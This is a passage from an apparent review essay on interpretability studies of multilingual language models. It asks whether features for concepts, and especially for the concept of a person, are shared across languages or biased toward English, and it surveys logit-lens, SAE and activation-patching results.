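The antonym study by Lindsey and colleagues is the best-known attempt to show what multilingual features do. They divided the task into an operation (finding an opposite), an operand (the word "small") and a language, then tried to change each separately.

To change the operation from antonym to synonym, the researchers took features from an English prompt that asked for a synonym of "small". In the original English, French and Chinese prompts, they suppressed the antonym features and activated these synonym features instead. The model then gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt, even though the synonym features came from English.

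To change the operand, the researchers replaced features for small size with features for heat, again taken from an English prompt. The model then gave the opposite of "hot" in English, French and Chinese. To change the language, they replaced a group of features that indicate the language of the text in the first few layers. The model still gave the opposite of "small", but in the new language.

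These experiments are much stronger evidence than overlap alone, because a feature that was active in French only by coincidence wouldn't produce the right French word if strengthened. But the synonym features had to be about four times as strong as normal before the answer changed, and the researchers used six times the normal strength. This suggests that they had found only part of the mechanism. Of the 27 features in the multilingual groups, only 10 had enough influence to appear in the simplified graphs for all three languages.

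An equivalent experiment for persons would take features from an English sentence that treats a being as a person and insert them into a French sentence about a statue. If the model then wrote that nobody may harm the statue without its consent, the features would produce some of the inferences that belong to the concept. "Opposite of small" is much easier to test because it has a short answer everyone accepts.

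Lindsey and colleagues also measured how many features languages share over a wider range of subjects. They had Claude translate paragraphs into French and Chinese, and recorded which features were active anywhere in each version. For each pair of languages, they divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. If the English and French versions each activate 300 features and have 100 in common, the overlap is 100 out of 500, or 20%. They compared this with the overlap between unrelated paragraphs, which shows how many features match even when the content differs.

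The overlap between languages was greatest in the middle layers. Anthropic reports that the proportion of shared features in Claude 3.5 Haiku was more than twice that in a smaller model, with the difference especially clear between languages with different scripts, such as English and Chinese. This compares only two models from one company, so it is weak evidence that larger models generally share more features.

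The use of translations also limits what the result can show about persons. When Claude translates a paragraph about persons into Chinese, it picks a Chinese word for "person" before any overlap is measured. A high overlap shows that the model processes its own translation like the original, but not that Chinese writers, starting from their own ideas, would have written about the same beings in the same way.

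### Does the result depend on the tool?

SAEs and CLTs might create some of the order that researchers find with them. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial check, because it studies a model's own neurons without training a second network. Most researchers had assumed that neurons were too muddled for this. Arora and colleagues needed about a hundredth as many neurons to account for the model's behaviour when they measured inside the part of the layer that processes tokens separately as when they measured at that part's output.

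Their main test was English grammar. They gave Llama 3.1 8B sentence openings such as "The athlete that the managers like" and measured its preference for "does" over "do". To find out which neurons mattered, they used a form of ablation (switching components off) that fixes every neuron outside a chosen group at its average value. If the model still prefers the right verb, the chosen group is enough for the task. With a better method of ranking neurons, about 200 were almost enough, which is similar to what SAE features achieve.

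Arora and colleagues also repeated parts of the Claude study in this model, including the Dallas example and the antonym task, which they tested with 54 examples. In the antonym task, they found neurons for particular languages, concepts and attributes, which fits the division that Lindsey and colleagues proposed, but they didn't find one neuron for "opposite" that worked everywhere. So the separation of language from meaning doesn't seem to be a product of CLTs. The single universal component for finding opposites might be a product of CLTs, or Llama might do this step differently from Claude. This is a reason to check any "person" feature with a second method before drawing conclusions from it.

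### Grammar in 23 languages

Brinkmann and colleagues tested many more languages than the Claude study did, but studied grammar. They compared Llama-3-8B, which Meta trained mainly on English, with Aya-23-8B, which its developers built for 23 languages. They took their sentences from a collection in which linguists have marked each word's grammar, including gender, number and tense.

They began by training a simple classifier for each combination of language and grammatical category. The classifier looks at activations from the model's middle layer and has to say, for example, whether a French sentence contains a plural. They then estimated how much each SAE feature affected the classifier's answer. Changing every feature in turn would take too long, so they used an approximation called attribution patching:

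effect ≈ slope × (new activity − old activity)

The slope is how fast the classifier's output changes when the feature's activity changes slightly. They used a more accurate version that averages several such slopes.

The study took the 32 most influential features for each language and category and compared the lists. Up to half of the features overlapped between languages, and the two models gave broadly similar results. One feature was among the most influential for grammatical gender in all 15 of the tested languages that have it. Overlap between different categories was much lower, at 13.9% on average, so most of these features weren't general-purpose grammar detectors. Singular number and masculine gender shared 40.6% of their features, probably because a word like French *il* ("he") marks both at once.

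Brinkmann and colleagues then ablated every feature that was on the list for at least two languages. In Llama 3, the classifiers' average accuracy fell to 61%, which they describe as near chance. When they ablated only the most multilingual quarter of those features, accuracy fell to 64%, so this small, widely shared set accounted for most of the drop.

The classifiers are not part of the model, though, so they might use information that the model doesn't use when generating text. The researchers therefore also changed grammatical features while the model was translating, and could alter the number, tense or gender of its output with few side effects. They restricted this test to English, French, German and Turkish so that they could check the translations by hand.

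This result should be applied to persons with caution. A feature that 15 languages share for grammatical gender mostly sorts nouns rather than distinguishing men from women. In French, for example, the word for "table" is feminine and the word for "book" is masculine. Linguists also broadly agree on what counts as a plural noun, and had recorded their answers before the experiment began. No comparable set of labels exists for persons, and a researcher who made one would have to decide whether to label a foetus or a river as a person.

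### Copying a concept between languages

Researchers can also look for shared meaning with activation patching, which doesn't require a feature dictionary. They run the model on two texts and copy activations from the first run into the second. If the second run's output changes, the copied activations carried information that the model uses.

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 7B two translation tasks. In one run, the model had to translate "book" from German into Italian, and in the other, "lemon" from French into Chinese. They copied the last token's activation from the first run into the second, one layer at a time. The model has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31.

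When the activation was copied from a layer up to 11, the model still wrote "lemon" in Chinese. When it was copied from a layer between 12 and 16, the model wrote *limone*, Italian for "lemon", and from later layers it wrote *libro*, Italian for "book". The middle result is the most informative because the copied activation changed the language without changing the concept. In this task, the model determines which language to write in before it determines which word to translate.

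This result alone doesn't show that languages share concepts. The model might keep "book in German" as a single unit and have a separate way of translating it into each other language. Dumas and colleagues designed a second experiment to rule that out. If an activation consists of a concept part and a language part, then averaging over several languages leaves the concept part unchanged:

average of (concept + language) = concept + average of the language parts

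But if concept and language are tangled together, the average should be a muddle that the model can't use.

They averaged the activations for "book" over several translation pairs, from German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian into Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean. This time they copied the average into the place where the model had read the French word for "lemon", in one layer and all the layers after it. The model wrote "book" in Chinese more reliably than when they copied from a single pair. Averaging over different example words within a single pair of languages brought no improvement, so the benefit came from mixing languages. Other models, including Llama 2 70B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B, also did better with the average.

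In a further test, the model defined the averaged concept in a chosen language about as well as when it saw the word itself. The definitions were scored automatically by their similarity to dictionary definitions. This may be the most promising part of the method for studying the concept of a person, because to define "person" the model has to give some account of what a person is, which it doesn't have to do to translate the word into Chinese.

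The main weakness is the choice of test words. Dumas and colleagues drew them from a list of 200 things that are easy to picture, such as a book, an ant or a cloud. They acknowledge that more complex concepts might behave differently, and that they didn't test concepts tied to one language, such as German *Waldeinsamkeit*, the feeling of being alone in the woods. The concept of a person probably falls between the easily pictured concepts and those tied to one language, since most languages have a word that translators use for it, but what makes someone a person can't be pictured.

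### What averaging removes

Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, used the same technique to find out when shared concepts appear during training. They studied EuroLLM-1.7B, a small model trained mainly on European languages, whose developers had saved copies of it throughout training. They tested 26 of these copies on 256 pairs of concepts, drawn from 398 nouns that human translators had rendered into each language. In one example, while the model was translating the Estonian word for "skirt" into French, they inserted an average for "mill" from other languages. The test counted as a success if the model wrote *moulin*.

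For most pairs of languages, the inserted average produced the right word at least as often as ordinary translation did, both in copies of the model from early in training and in later ones. Activations from a purely English task worked no better than the multilingual average when the output was Russian or Chinese. These results count against the idea that a model first builds a separate set of concepts for each language and merges them later.

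Languages still differed in how well they connected to the shared concepts. English gained most from the inserted averages, followed by Chinese and then Russian, which matches their order by share of the training text. Rare words did worse than common ones. If this holds for words about persons, the shared representation would fit English best, and a word like Akan *onipa* might barely connect to it.

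Körner and colleagues also had native speakers read the model's answers. This showed that some of the apparent improvement came from the model choosing a different meaning of an ambiguous word, not from better translation. French *avocat* can mean "attorney" or "avocado", and the model might write "avocado" without the inserted average but wrote "attorney" with it. Its answer for Spanish *mañana* changed from "morning" to "tomorrow". Other languages usually have separate words for these meanings, so an average over several languages keeps the sense they share and drops the one specific to Spanish or French.

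Dumas and colleagues compared averaging to a majority vote, which reduces the noise in each language's version of the concept. The *avocat* example shows that a minority meaning can be real and not noise. This matters more for the concept of a person than for the concept of a mill. French *personne* means "person" but also "nobody", and Akan speakers use *onipa* both for any human being and as praise for a good one. Averaging such words would probably preserve something close to "human being" and lose the moral use. The result would look like one concept shared by all languages, but averaging would have produced much of the agreement.

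A similar problem affects the scoring. The word list gives "wife" as the translation of French *femme*, so the model's answer "woman" counted as a mistake until somebody checked it. Any automatic test of words for persons would need the same checking by people who know how speakers use those words.

### Which concepts have researchers tested?

Together, these studies cover a fairly narrow set of concepts:

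| Kind of concept | Examples | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Opposites, synonyms and qualities | small, large, hot | Lindsey and colleagues |
| Grammatical categories | gender, number, tense | Brinkmann and colleagues |
| Things that are easy to picture | book, lemon, cloud | Dumas and colleagues |
| A wider range of nouns | skirt, mill, poverty, culture, wife, sinner | Körner and colleagues |
| Function words and familiar series | prepositions, weekdays, seasons | Harrasse and colleagues |

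Few of these are social, and hardly any are contested. Lindsey and colleagues translated paragraphs on many topics, possibly including moral ones, but the overlap measure doesn't distinguish between topics. Harrasse and colleagues used the prompt "the opposite of 'men' is", which concerns human beings but tests only a familiar pair of words.

The nouns in the last study of shared concepts during training come closest to the concept of a person. They include "wife", "aunt", "actor", "attorney" and "sinner", which all apply to persons in particular roles. People disagree about who is a sinner and whether anyone is, but the model passes the test if it translates *pécheur* as "sinner" and not "fisherman" (*pêcheur*). A Calvinist and an atheist could both translate the word correctly while disagreeing about whether there are any sinners.

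## Is the shared space an effect of English-dominant data?

A model might correctly translate *pécheur* into Chinese by way of the English word "sinner". Researchers often describe a model's middle layers as a shared space, because activity there looks alike for sentences with the same meaning in different languages. If that space were really English, a model could treat French and Chinese text alike even though French and Chinese speakers had no concept in common. It would have one concept of a person because it had learned one from English and attached other languages' words to it.

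Many people already assumed that language models think in English when, in 2024, a simple technique appeared to confirm it.

### Reading the middle layers

The technique is the logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. After its last layer, a model has to turn an activation into a choice of next token. It does this with a fixed set of weights for every token in its vocabulary:

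score of token t = u_t · h

probability of token t = e^(score of t) / Σ e^(score), summed over all tokens

Here h is the activation and u_t is the list of weights for token t. The score is called a logit. Activations in earlier layers have the same length, so a researcher can apply the same step to them to see roughly which word the model would produce if it stopped at that layer.

*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) applied the lens to Llama 2, which Meta trained on text that was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. One prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations, followed by *fleur*. The last layer gave the Chinese word for "flower". Some layers earlier, the lens gave the English word "flower", although the prompt contained no English.

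The same thing happened with many other words and when the model had to fill a gap in a Chinese sentence. In the largest version, which has 80 layers, the lens produced no sensible word in the first 40. English words ranked above Chinese words from about layer 41 to layer 70, and this order reversed only in the last ten layers.

Wendler and colleagues reject the conclusion that Llama 2 translates into English and back. They measured how closely activations align with output tokens of any language. On a scale where a typical output token scores 100%, the activations scored about 20% until layer 70, then rose to about 30%. Most of what the middle layers contain therefore has little to do with choosing the next token.

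The lens can't detect this remainder. If an activation is *a* + *r*, and the remainder *r* is at right angles to the weights *u_t* of every token *t*, then *u_t* · *r* is zero and each token's score depends only on *a*. Later layers can still use *r*, which might hold the context or the language the prompt asked for.

The lens can also make a slight preference for English look like a strong one. If an activation gives "flower" a score of 6 and its Chinese equivalent a score of 4, and all other scores are negligible, the probabilities are 88% and 12%. The activation is fairly close to both words, but someone who looks only at the top word sees only the English one.

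Wendler and colleagues conclude that the middle layers work with concepts, and that these concepts are "biased toward English" because they lie closer to English words than to words in other languages. But an activation for French *personne* could lie nearest to the English word "person" without the model having an English view of which beings are persons. Menkiti and Gyekye both wrote in English and used the word "person" for views that contradict each other.

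### Content words and grammar

Single words are an artificial test, since people mostly use models to write sentences. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, had four models write 720 sentences each. They used the logit lens to check whether each word's English equivalent appeared in earlier layers. When Llama 3.1 70B continued a French sentence about a boat, the English for *eau* (water), *lac* (lake) and *soleil* (sun) appeared before the French words did, but the English for *le* (the) did not.

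Nouns and verbs often had an English stage, while prepositions, articles and conjunctions rarely did in Llama 3.1 or the larger version of Aya 23. A likely reason is that a model can select the idea of a lake before it selects a language, but the choice between *le* and *la* depends on the gender of the French noun.

The share of words with an English stage also varied between models. In Mandarin text, it was 71% in Gemma 2 27B, 69% in Mixtral 8x22B, 55% in Llama 3.1 and 41% in Aya. Gemma's developers trained it mainly on English, so training on more languages probably lowers the share. But the models also differ in size and design, and Schut and colleagues note that the number of languages doesn't explain the gap between Mixtral and Llama.

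The word "person" is a noun, so it probably has an English stage in most of these models. Grammatical person is harder to predict, because verb endings belong to the grammar of each language, but in one Dutch sentence the pronoun "they" appeared in English first.

Schut and colleagues also tried to change what the models wrote. They made a "steering vector" for a topic such as animals by subtracting the activations on other sentences from the activations on sentences about animals, then added the vector to the model's activations as it wrote. A trial succeeded if the model wrote a coherent sentence containing the right word. Vectors made from English sentences worked better than those made from sentences in the language the model was writing.

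They take this as evidence that the models choose such words in English. It is better evidence than the logit lens alone, because the vectors changed the output. But a model that has read far more English than Dutch probably represents the topic of an English sentence more precisely, so an English vector would contain less noise. English vectors would then work best even if the shared concept were not itself English. Körner and colleagues' study gives this explanation some support, since activations from a purely English task worked no better than a multilingual average when the output was Russian or Chinese.

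One of Schut and colleagues' own experiments also suggests that content and language are partly separate. They took the activations for "the capital of Canada" in two languages, such as English and Dutch, and mixed them in varying proportions. If each activation is the sum of a part for Ottawa and a part for the language, then

mixture = Ottawa + α · Dutch + (1 − α) · English

and changing α should change only the language of the answer. The models' accuracy on such questions stayed about the same as the proportions changed. They did tend to answer in English.

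### Does the answer depend on the instrument?

If a model's middle layers were simply in English, different ways of measuring their language should agree. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) tested this by applying three methods to the same activations.

The researchers began with the logit lens. Their second method, the tuned lens, first adjusts each middle-layer activation to resemble the final one. The third method doesn't use output words. For each layer, the researchers fitted a normal distribution to the activations from text in each language, then calculated which language's distribution a new activation most probably belonged to.

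The logit lens gave English much more weight than the cloud method did, especially in the third quarter of the layers. The gap was widest in moderately multilingual models such as Llama 3.1, where the logit lens still showed a lot of English but the cloud method already gave more weight to the languages of the task. The tuned lens also showed little English, but this is weak evidence because the tuned lens learns to predict the model's final output and so would tend to erase any earlier English stage. Wendler and colleagues had avoided it for this reason.

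The English signal also varied by model. In translation tasks that didn't involve English, it was strong in Llama 2, weaker in Aya 23, and weakest in Apertus 8B, the most multilingual of the three. Bayazit and colleagues therefore advise against assuming that any of these methods directly shows which language a model uses internally.

Another problem is that the methods for identifying an activation's language divide its probability among a fixed list of languages, with no option for "none". An activation that represented a person without belonging to any language would still be scored as partly English or partly French.

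In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) found a similar contrast between models when they asked factual questions in Chinese. They used the logit lens to find the ten most likely tokens at each layer, then identified each token's language. In Llama 2 7B, English dominated the middle and upper layers. In BLOOM-560M, whose training text was 31.3% English, the same layers contained a mixture of English, French, Spanish and German. The mixture was similar for questions in other languages, which suggests that BLOOM also has a shared space, but one further from English.

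This comparison is rough, because Llama 2 7B has more than ten times as many parameters and the two models have different vocabularies. The language of a single token is also hard to identify, since "an", for example, is common in English, French and German. Still, the results fit those from Aya and Apertus and make it unlikely that every multilingual model works in English.

Wang and colleagues also found that models can lose a correct answer in their last few layers. When they asked Llama 2 in Chinese for the capital of Canada, the middle layers contained "Ottawa" in English, but the model wrote the Chinese for "Toronto". A model might likewise give different answers in English and Chinese about whether a company is a person because of an error in its last few layers. Researchers would have to rule this out before concluding that the model had two conceptions of a person.

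### When does a model commit to a language?

The antonym experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku suggest a more limited role for English. Features for "large" were active in English, French and Chinese, but they raised the probability of the English word more directly. The French and Chinese answers depended more on extra features for writing a particular word in a particular language. Features for an English quotation mark worked partly by switching off features that would have suppressed the English word. English is therefore the model's default output language, which is compatible with the three languages sharing a concept of largeness.

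In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) used activation patching to find out when an answer's language and content begin to affect the output. They looked for sentences that a model translated well in one direction, such as Hindi to English, but badly in another, such as Kashmiri to Chinese. They then copied the last prompt token's activation from the good run into the bad one, one layer at a time.

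In Gemma 3 4B, copying an activation had almost no effect before layer 15, but at layers 15 and 16 it made the model switch to English. An activation from a different sentence worked equally well, as did an average over many sentences, so the switch did not depend on the sentence's meaning. At layer 17, it began to matter whether the activation came from the right sentence.

A reading test with four possible answers gave the same result. Copying from a run in which the model had answered the same question correctly in another language raised accuracy from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17. Copying from a different question left accuracy near the 25% expected from guessing. The model chose between closely related languages, such as Swedish and Norwegian, only at about layer 24.

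The order was the same in two other models:

| Model | Layers | Switch to English | Content | Choice between related languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

In Llama, the switch to English happened gradually over several layers, so the first two stages were less distinct. Dumas and colleagues had also found that in Llama 2 the output language was determined in earlier layers than the word.

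These results suggest that some of the English in the middle layers is a setting for the output language. If this English were a translation of the sentence, an activation from an unrelated sentence should not have worked as well. If so, a model could write English by default and still have learned its concept of a person from text in many languages.

The experiment has two limits, however. The English activations came from prompts that asked for English, so the experiment shows that a choice of English takes effect early, but not that every prompt passes through English. Qian and Scherrer also changed only the last token, and the content of the sentence could already have been present at other tokens, in a form closer to English or further from it.

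### Training a model without English

Studies of finished models can't establish whether sharing depends on English, because English is nearly always in the training text. Harrasse and colleagues provide more informative evidence with a small model trained on only French, German, Arabic and Chinese. Its multilingual score rose and fell across the layers in the same pattern as in their four matching models, whose training text ranged from 90% to 20% English.

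If the other languages had been connected only through English, removing English should have flattened the curve. No other language was an obvious replacement for it, since all four languages had equal shares of the data.

A little English probably remained. The researchers built the models' vocabulary from text in all five languages, so it included fragments of English words, and French and German web pages contain English names and phrases. But this small amount of English seems unlikely to have connected Arabic to Chinese.

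The 4-layer models, which lacked this rise and fall, also learned from different text, a collection of simple stories translated into all five languages. Comparing them with the 12-layer models therefore doesn't isolate the effect of size or depth.

Languages can therefore share features without English, at least in small models, but the shared features of a model trained mostly on English could still have English content. A child who grows up with French and Arabic will connect the two languages without English. We can't infer from this how another child understands French words for persons if nine-tenths of what she hears is English.

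Other results from Harrasse and colleagues show that the amount of English in the training data does affect the sharing. They compared the features most specific to each language. As the proportion of English grew, the overlap between English and the other languages rose from 77% to 84%. The other languages overlapped more with each other, at 89%, but they too moved towards English as its proportion increased. Harrasse and colleagues call English a "convergence point" and conclude that the training mixture partly drives the sharing.

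This is compatible with their claim that the shared space is a property of the architecture. A model with limited capacity may share features between languages whichever ones it learns, while the mix of languages in its training data determines which language those features resemble most.

Models trained on equal shares of text in each language still performed better in English. This was partly because the vocabulary split many Arabic words into small fragments, which the first few layers had to put back together.

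### Does the training mixture change the concepts?

Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Double Trouble*, come closer to testing the content of shared concepts. They trained 40 small models, some on English alone and others on English and one of eight other languages, to see whether learning a second language such as Chinese or Persian changed how a model represented English words.

Two separately trained models arrange their activations differently even if they have learned the same things. The researchers therefore used 3,000 common English words to rotate one model's activations into line with the other's. They then took 1,000 other English concepts and measured where each fell on 50 contrasts, such as red and white or individual and collective:

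position = x · u

x is the activation for the concept, and u is the direction from one end of the contrast to the other. If "wedding dress" has position 0.6 between red and white in one model and 0.2 in the other, the difference is 0.4. Two English-only models also differ by chance. If they differ by 0.1 on average, the excess is 0.3.

The excess was above zero in all 32 comparisons, though the estimates for some languages were uncertain. On average, it was largest in the middle layers, where other studies find the most sharing between languages. So the content of the layers that look most alike across languages may also depend most on the training mixture.

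However, adding a second language also changes how much training or how much English a model gets. The bilingual model in each pair had either the same amount of English as its counterpart and twice the total training, or the same total training and half the English. Mukherjee and colleagues found an excess in both comparisons, but neither comparison rules out both explanations. Different second languages moved some concepts in opposite directions, which is some evidence against both, because all the bilingual models had the same amount of English and of training. They give twelve examples of this, too few to show how common it is.

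The 1,000 concepts include family and kinship, law, religion and social identity, which are closer to the concept of a person than lemons and clouds are. The study measures how other languages affect English concepts, but the English-dominance hypothesis concerns the reverse effect, which would probably be larger in a model trained on nine times as much English as all other languages combined. The same method could test the hypothesis on the contrast between "someone" and "something" by measuring where the Chinese words for a company, a river and an ancestor fall as the share of English in training increases.

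### Three ways for English to enter the results

English can make a model's concept of a person look uniform across languages in three ways, only the first of which involves the model itself. The training text may be mostly English, so the model learns the English conception and applies it in other languages. Researchers' tools may be better at finding English features, or the test sentences may be translations from English.

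Harrasse and colleagues addressed possible bias from the tools by training their CLTs on equal amounts of activity from each language. They argue that a fair comparison requires this, but they didn't train a second set on English-heavy text to see how much difference it makes, which would be fairly simple to do. If an English-heavy CLT had one feature for persons where a balanced CLT had three, the apparent uniformity would have come from the tool.

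A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can also miss the influence of English. Qian and Scherrer tried to reproduce the early switch to English in Gemma using SAE features. When they copied whole activations, 76% to 97% of the answers were in English, but when they changed only the selected features, 5% or less were. The SAE reconstructed the activations accurately, so even a good SAE may fail to isolate an English signal that affects the output.

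The logit lens has a similar problem because it can show a concept only through tokens in the model's vocabulary. Wendler and colleagues chose Chinese words that were single tokens in Llama 2, but only 13% of the Russian words they used were single tokens. A model would probably split the Akan word *onipa* into fragments, so the lens might show "person" simply because the vocabulary has no single token for *onipa*.

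Translated tests are the hardest of the three to avoid. FLORES, a standard collection for comparing languages, consists of sentences that professional translators translated from English into about 200 languages. Qian and Scherrer used an extended version of it, and the passages in their reading test also come from FLORES sentences. Even studies of English bias often start from English. Wendler and colleagues had GPT-4 write their gap-filling sentences in English before translating them, and Wang and colleagues did much the same with their question templates.

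A test translated from English can contain only ideas that someone first expressed in English. If a sentence has no good equivalent in another language, the translators must paraphrase it or the researchers must drop it, so the test covers the part of each language that matches English best. This could have a large effect on the results. For example, a language might have 100 words for kinds of beings, 80 of them with close English equivalents. If a model shares 90% of its features between the two languages for those 80 words and 30% for the other 20, the true average is 78%, but a translated test would give 90%.

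Concepts of a person are especially vulnerable to this. A translator given "He is cruel" will probably choose the ordinary Akan word for "cruel" and never write *onnye nipa*, "he is not a person". A translator putting "My grandfather spoke to me" into Ojibwa will use the word for a grandfather, but nothing in the English sentence suggests that this word can also refer to thunder. The languages would then appear to agree because the test left out the uses on which they differ.

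A better test would start with sentences that Akan speakers wrote for each other. Translators could put each one into English in several ways, such as "he is not a person" and "he is cruel", and researchers could see which version shares more features with the original. The researchers would also need to compare ordinary Akan sentences, such as "he is not at home", with their English translations. A model trained on little Akan may share few features between Akan and English on any subject, so the results would point to a difference in the concept only if sentences about persons shared even fewer features than the ordinary ones.

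## Does a shared feature do the same work in every language?

Even if Akan and English sentences about persons shared as many features as sentences about anything else, those features could have different effects in the two languages. A feature might be active whenever a text mentions a person, but lead the model to write about consent in English and about kinship in Akan. In 2026, several groups of researchers tested for such differences by changing a model's activity in one language after another and comparing the effects. They found some mechanisms that work in many languages, but also many features that are active across languages and have little or inconsistent effect.

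### Measuring similar activity

A common measure of similar activity is centered kernel alignment (CKA). A researcher takes the same items in two languages, such as 100 sentences and their translations. Within each language, she subtracts the average activation and then calculates how similar each item's activation is to every other item's. This gives her one table of similarities for each language, and CKA measures how closely the two tables match:

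CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² × Σ L_ij²)

K_ij is the similarity between items i and j in the first language, and L_ij is their similarity in the second. The result ranges from 0 to 1 and is high if, for example, "judge" and "child" are close together and far from "company" in both French and Chinese.

CKA compares only these patterns of similarity, so it can be perfect even if the activations are opposites. Suppose each activation is a single number. In French, the numbers are 1 for "judge", 1 for "child" and −2 for "company", and in Chinese they are −1, −1 and 2. Each similarity is the product of two numbers from the same language, so the minus signs cancel, the similarities are the same in both languages and CKA is 1. But a later part of the model that responds to numbers above zero would respond to "judge" and "child" in French, and to "company" in Chinese.

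### Exchanging features between languages

*Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (Bogdanov and Huang, 2026) tested whether higher CKA makes features interchangeable. Bogdanov and Huang gave five models, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, school maths problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. Each model worked out every problem separately in each language, and they kept the problems that it solved in all six.

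At each layer, they trained an ordinary SAE and a "geometry-invariant" one, which was also trained to represent the same problem with similar features in every language. The added objective raised CKA at nearly all of the 78 layers they studied.

They then exchanged feature strengths between languages. While a model processed its Chinese solution, for example, they took the features that were active in both the Chinese and the French solutions and gave them their French strengths. If these features do the same work in both languages, the model's prediction of the next token should hardly change. The researchers measured the change with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical:

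disruption per feature = (KL between languages − KL within a language) / number of shared features

The geometry-invariant SAE reduced this disruption reliably only where languages already shared a moderate proportion of their features:

| Group | Features shared in the ordinary SAE | Layers | Layers where disruption fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-sharing | under 15% | 37 | 49% |
| Convergent | 15–60% | 24 | 83% |
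| Saturated | over 60% | 17 | 6% |

Most layers of the two Qwen models were in the convergent group, and most layers of Llama and Phi were in the low-sharing group. Every layer of Gemma was in the saturated group. In Gemma, the geometry-invariant SAE raised CKA by 0.25 to 0.41, but exchanging features became more disruptive at all 16 layers.

Sharing nearly all active features doesn't show that the features are interchangeable across languages. Gemma's languages shared about 90% of theirs, which makes it the apparent best case for a common set of concepts. But at the layer with the most sharing, exchanging the strengths of those features changed the model's most likely next token 63% of the time. This result doesn't mean that Gemma's languages have less in common than Llama's, because exchanging nearly all of the active features is a much bigger change than exchanging the 4% to 6% that Llama's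 languages share.

The exchanged features did carry information about the problem, since swapping in feature strengths from the same problem in another language disrupted the model less than swapping in strengths from a different problem in 12 of 14 comparisons. But the most consistently shared features marked the structure of the solution, such as the punctuation at the end of a sentence or the verb that introduces the answer. A study of persons could find many shared features of this kind in any set of translated stories. And unlike the maths problems, questions about persons often have different answers in different languages.

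### Features that recur but have little effect

Another way to look for a common mechanism is to collect features that recur across languages. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) did this for features that might make a model start translating. It searched Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 in four settings: English to Chinese with English instructions, Chinese to English with Chinese instructions, and Chinese to Japanese with each instruction language. In each model, 22 features recurred in all four settings, though the matching count is a coincidence.

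The researchers then doubled the strength of each feature or switched it off, and scored the translations with COMET, an automatic measure of quality. Only one feature in each model behaved as a translation switch should. In Gemma 2, doubling that feature raised the score by 2.3 to 5.2 points across the four settings, and switching it off lowered the score by 0.5 to 5.9 points.

Most of the others changed the score by a point or two at most, and not always in the same direction. One feature in Gemma 2's last layers would look shared if judged only by where it was active, but it had large effects that depended on the languages. Switching it off lowered the score by about 9 to 12 points in three settings and raised it by 3 points when the model translated from Chinese into English.

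The two successful features are good evidence that a single feature can do the same job in many languages. Nguyen and colleagues tested them in 23 settings that also included Arabic, Russian and Vietnamese. Doubling the feature improved translation in every setting in Gemma 2 and all but one in Gemma 3, including settings with no English in the source, the instructions or the output. The other 21 features may also do something useful that a translation score doesn't measure. A feature for persons would need a test suited to it, such as whether the model treats breaking a promise to someone as wrong.

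### Grammar that transfers by degrees

The studies so far started from an SAE's features. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, avoided SAEs, partly because they are unstable, and searched directly for a direction that controls a grammatical choice. They began with pairs of sentence openings such as "The man near the cabinet" and "The men near the cabinet", which continue with "is" and "are". If b is the activation for the first opening and s the activation for the second, the researchers replaced b with

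b + (s · a − b · a) a

This changes b only along the direction a, and training adjusts a until the model writes "are" after "The man near the cabinet". They then tested, without further training, whether the same direction changed *è* ("is") to *sono* ("are") in Italian sentences.

The tests covered agreement in number, the choice between "he" and "she" after a name, and questions such as "I know what she saw". Across 15 languages and four models, directions found in one language worked significantly better in other languages than on controls, such as the same openings with random words as the answers. So these models use some of the same grammatical mechanisms in different languages.

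Transfer was weaker between languages with less similar grammar, for all three constructions and at every position in the sentence. Belonging to the same language family predicted transfer less consistently, and larger models did not transfer significantly more or less than smaller ones. Twelve of the 15 languages are Indo-European, so the study covers only part of the range of human grammars.

A feature for persons found in English might follow the same pattern and work better in Dutch than in Korean. But this alone would not show that English speakers' ideas about persons are closer to Dutch speakers' than to Korean speakers', because similar grammar could produce the same result. Comparing Hungarian and German would better separate the two explanations, because their grammars are very different but Hungarians and Austrians probably have fairly similar views about who is a person. If a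 feature transferred well between Hungarian and German, and poorly between languages with similar grammar but different customs, culture would be the more likely explanation.

### The same language in two scripts

Writing systems differ too, and a model may split the same word into completely different tokens in each. Serbian allows researchers to change the script and nothing else, because Serbian speakers use both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabets and can convert one into the other almost letter by letter. Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, compared the SAE features for 30 Serbian sentences in both scripts, using five Gemma models. The overlap is the same ratio as in the Claude study, so 1 would mean that both sentences activate exactly the same features:

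| Sentences compared | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Same sentence, two scripts | 0.58 |
| Sentence and its paraphrase, two scripts | 0.47 |
| Unrelated Serbian sentences, two scripts | 0.28 |
| Unrelated Serbian and English sentences | 0.19 |

Changing the script made slightly less difference than rewording a sentence in the same script, which gave an overlap of about 0.54. In the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, the overlap between scripts rose to 0.65. This is good evidence that many features respond to something more abstract than spelling.

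Two versions of a Serbian sentence have exactly the same meaning but share only about 60% of the features active for either one, while even unrelated Serbian sentences share 28%. So if French and Chinese sentences about persons had an overlap of 50%, that would not show whether the French and the Chinese agree about persons. Karne acknowledges that overlap does not establish what the features cause.

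### Features that belong to one language

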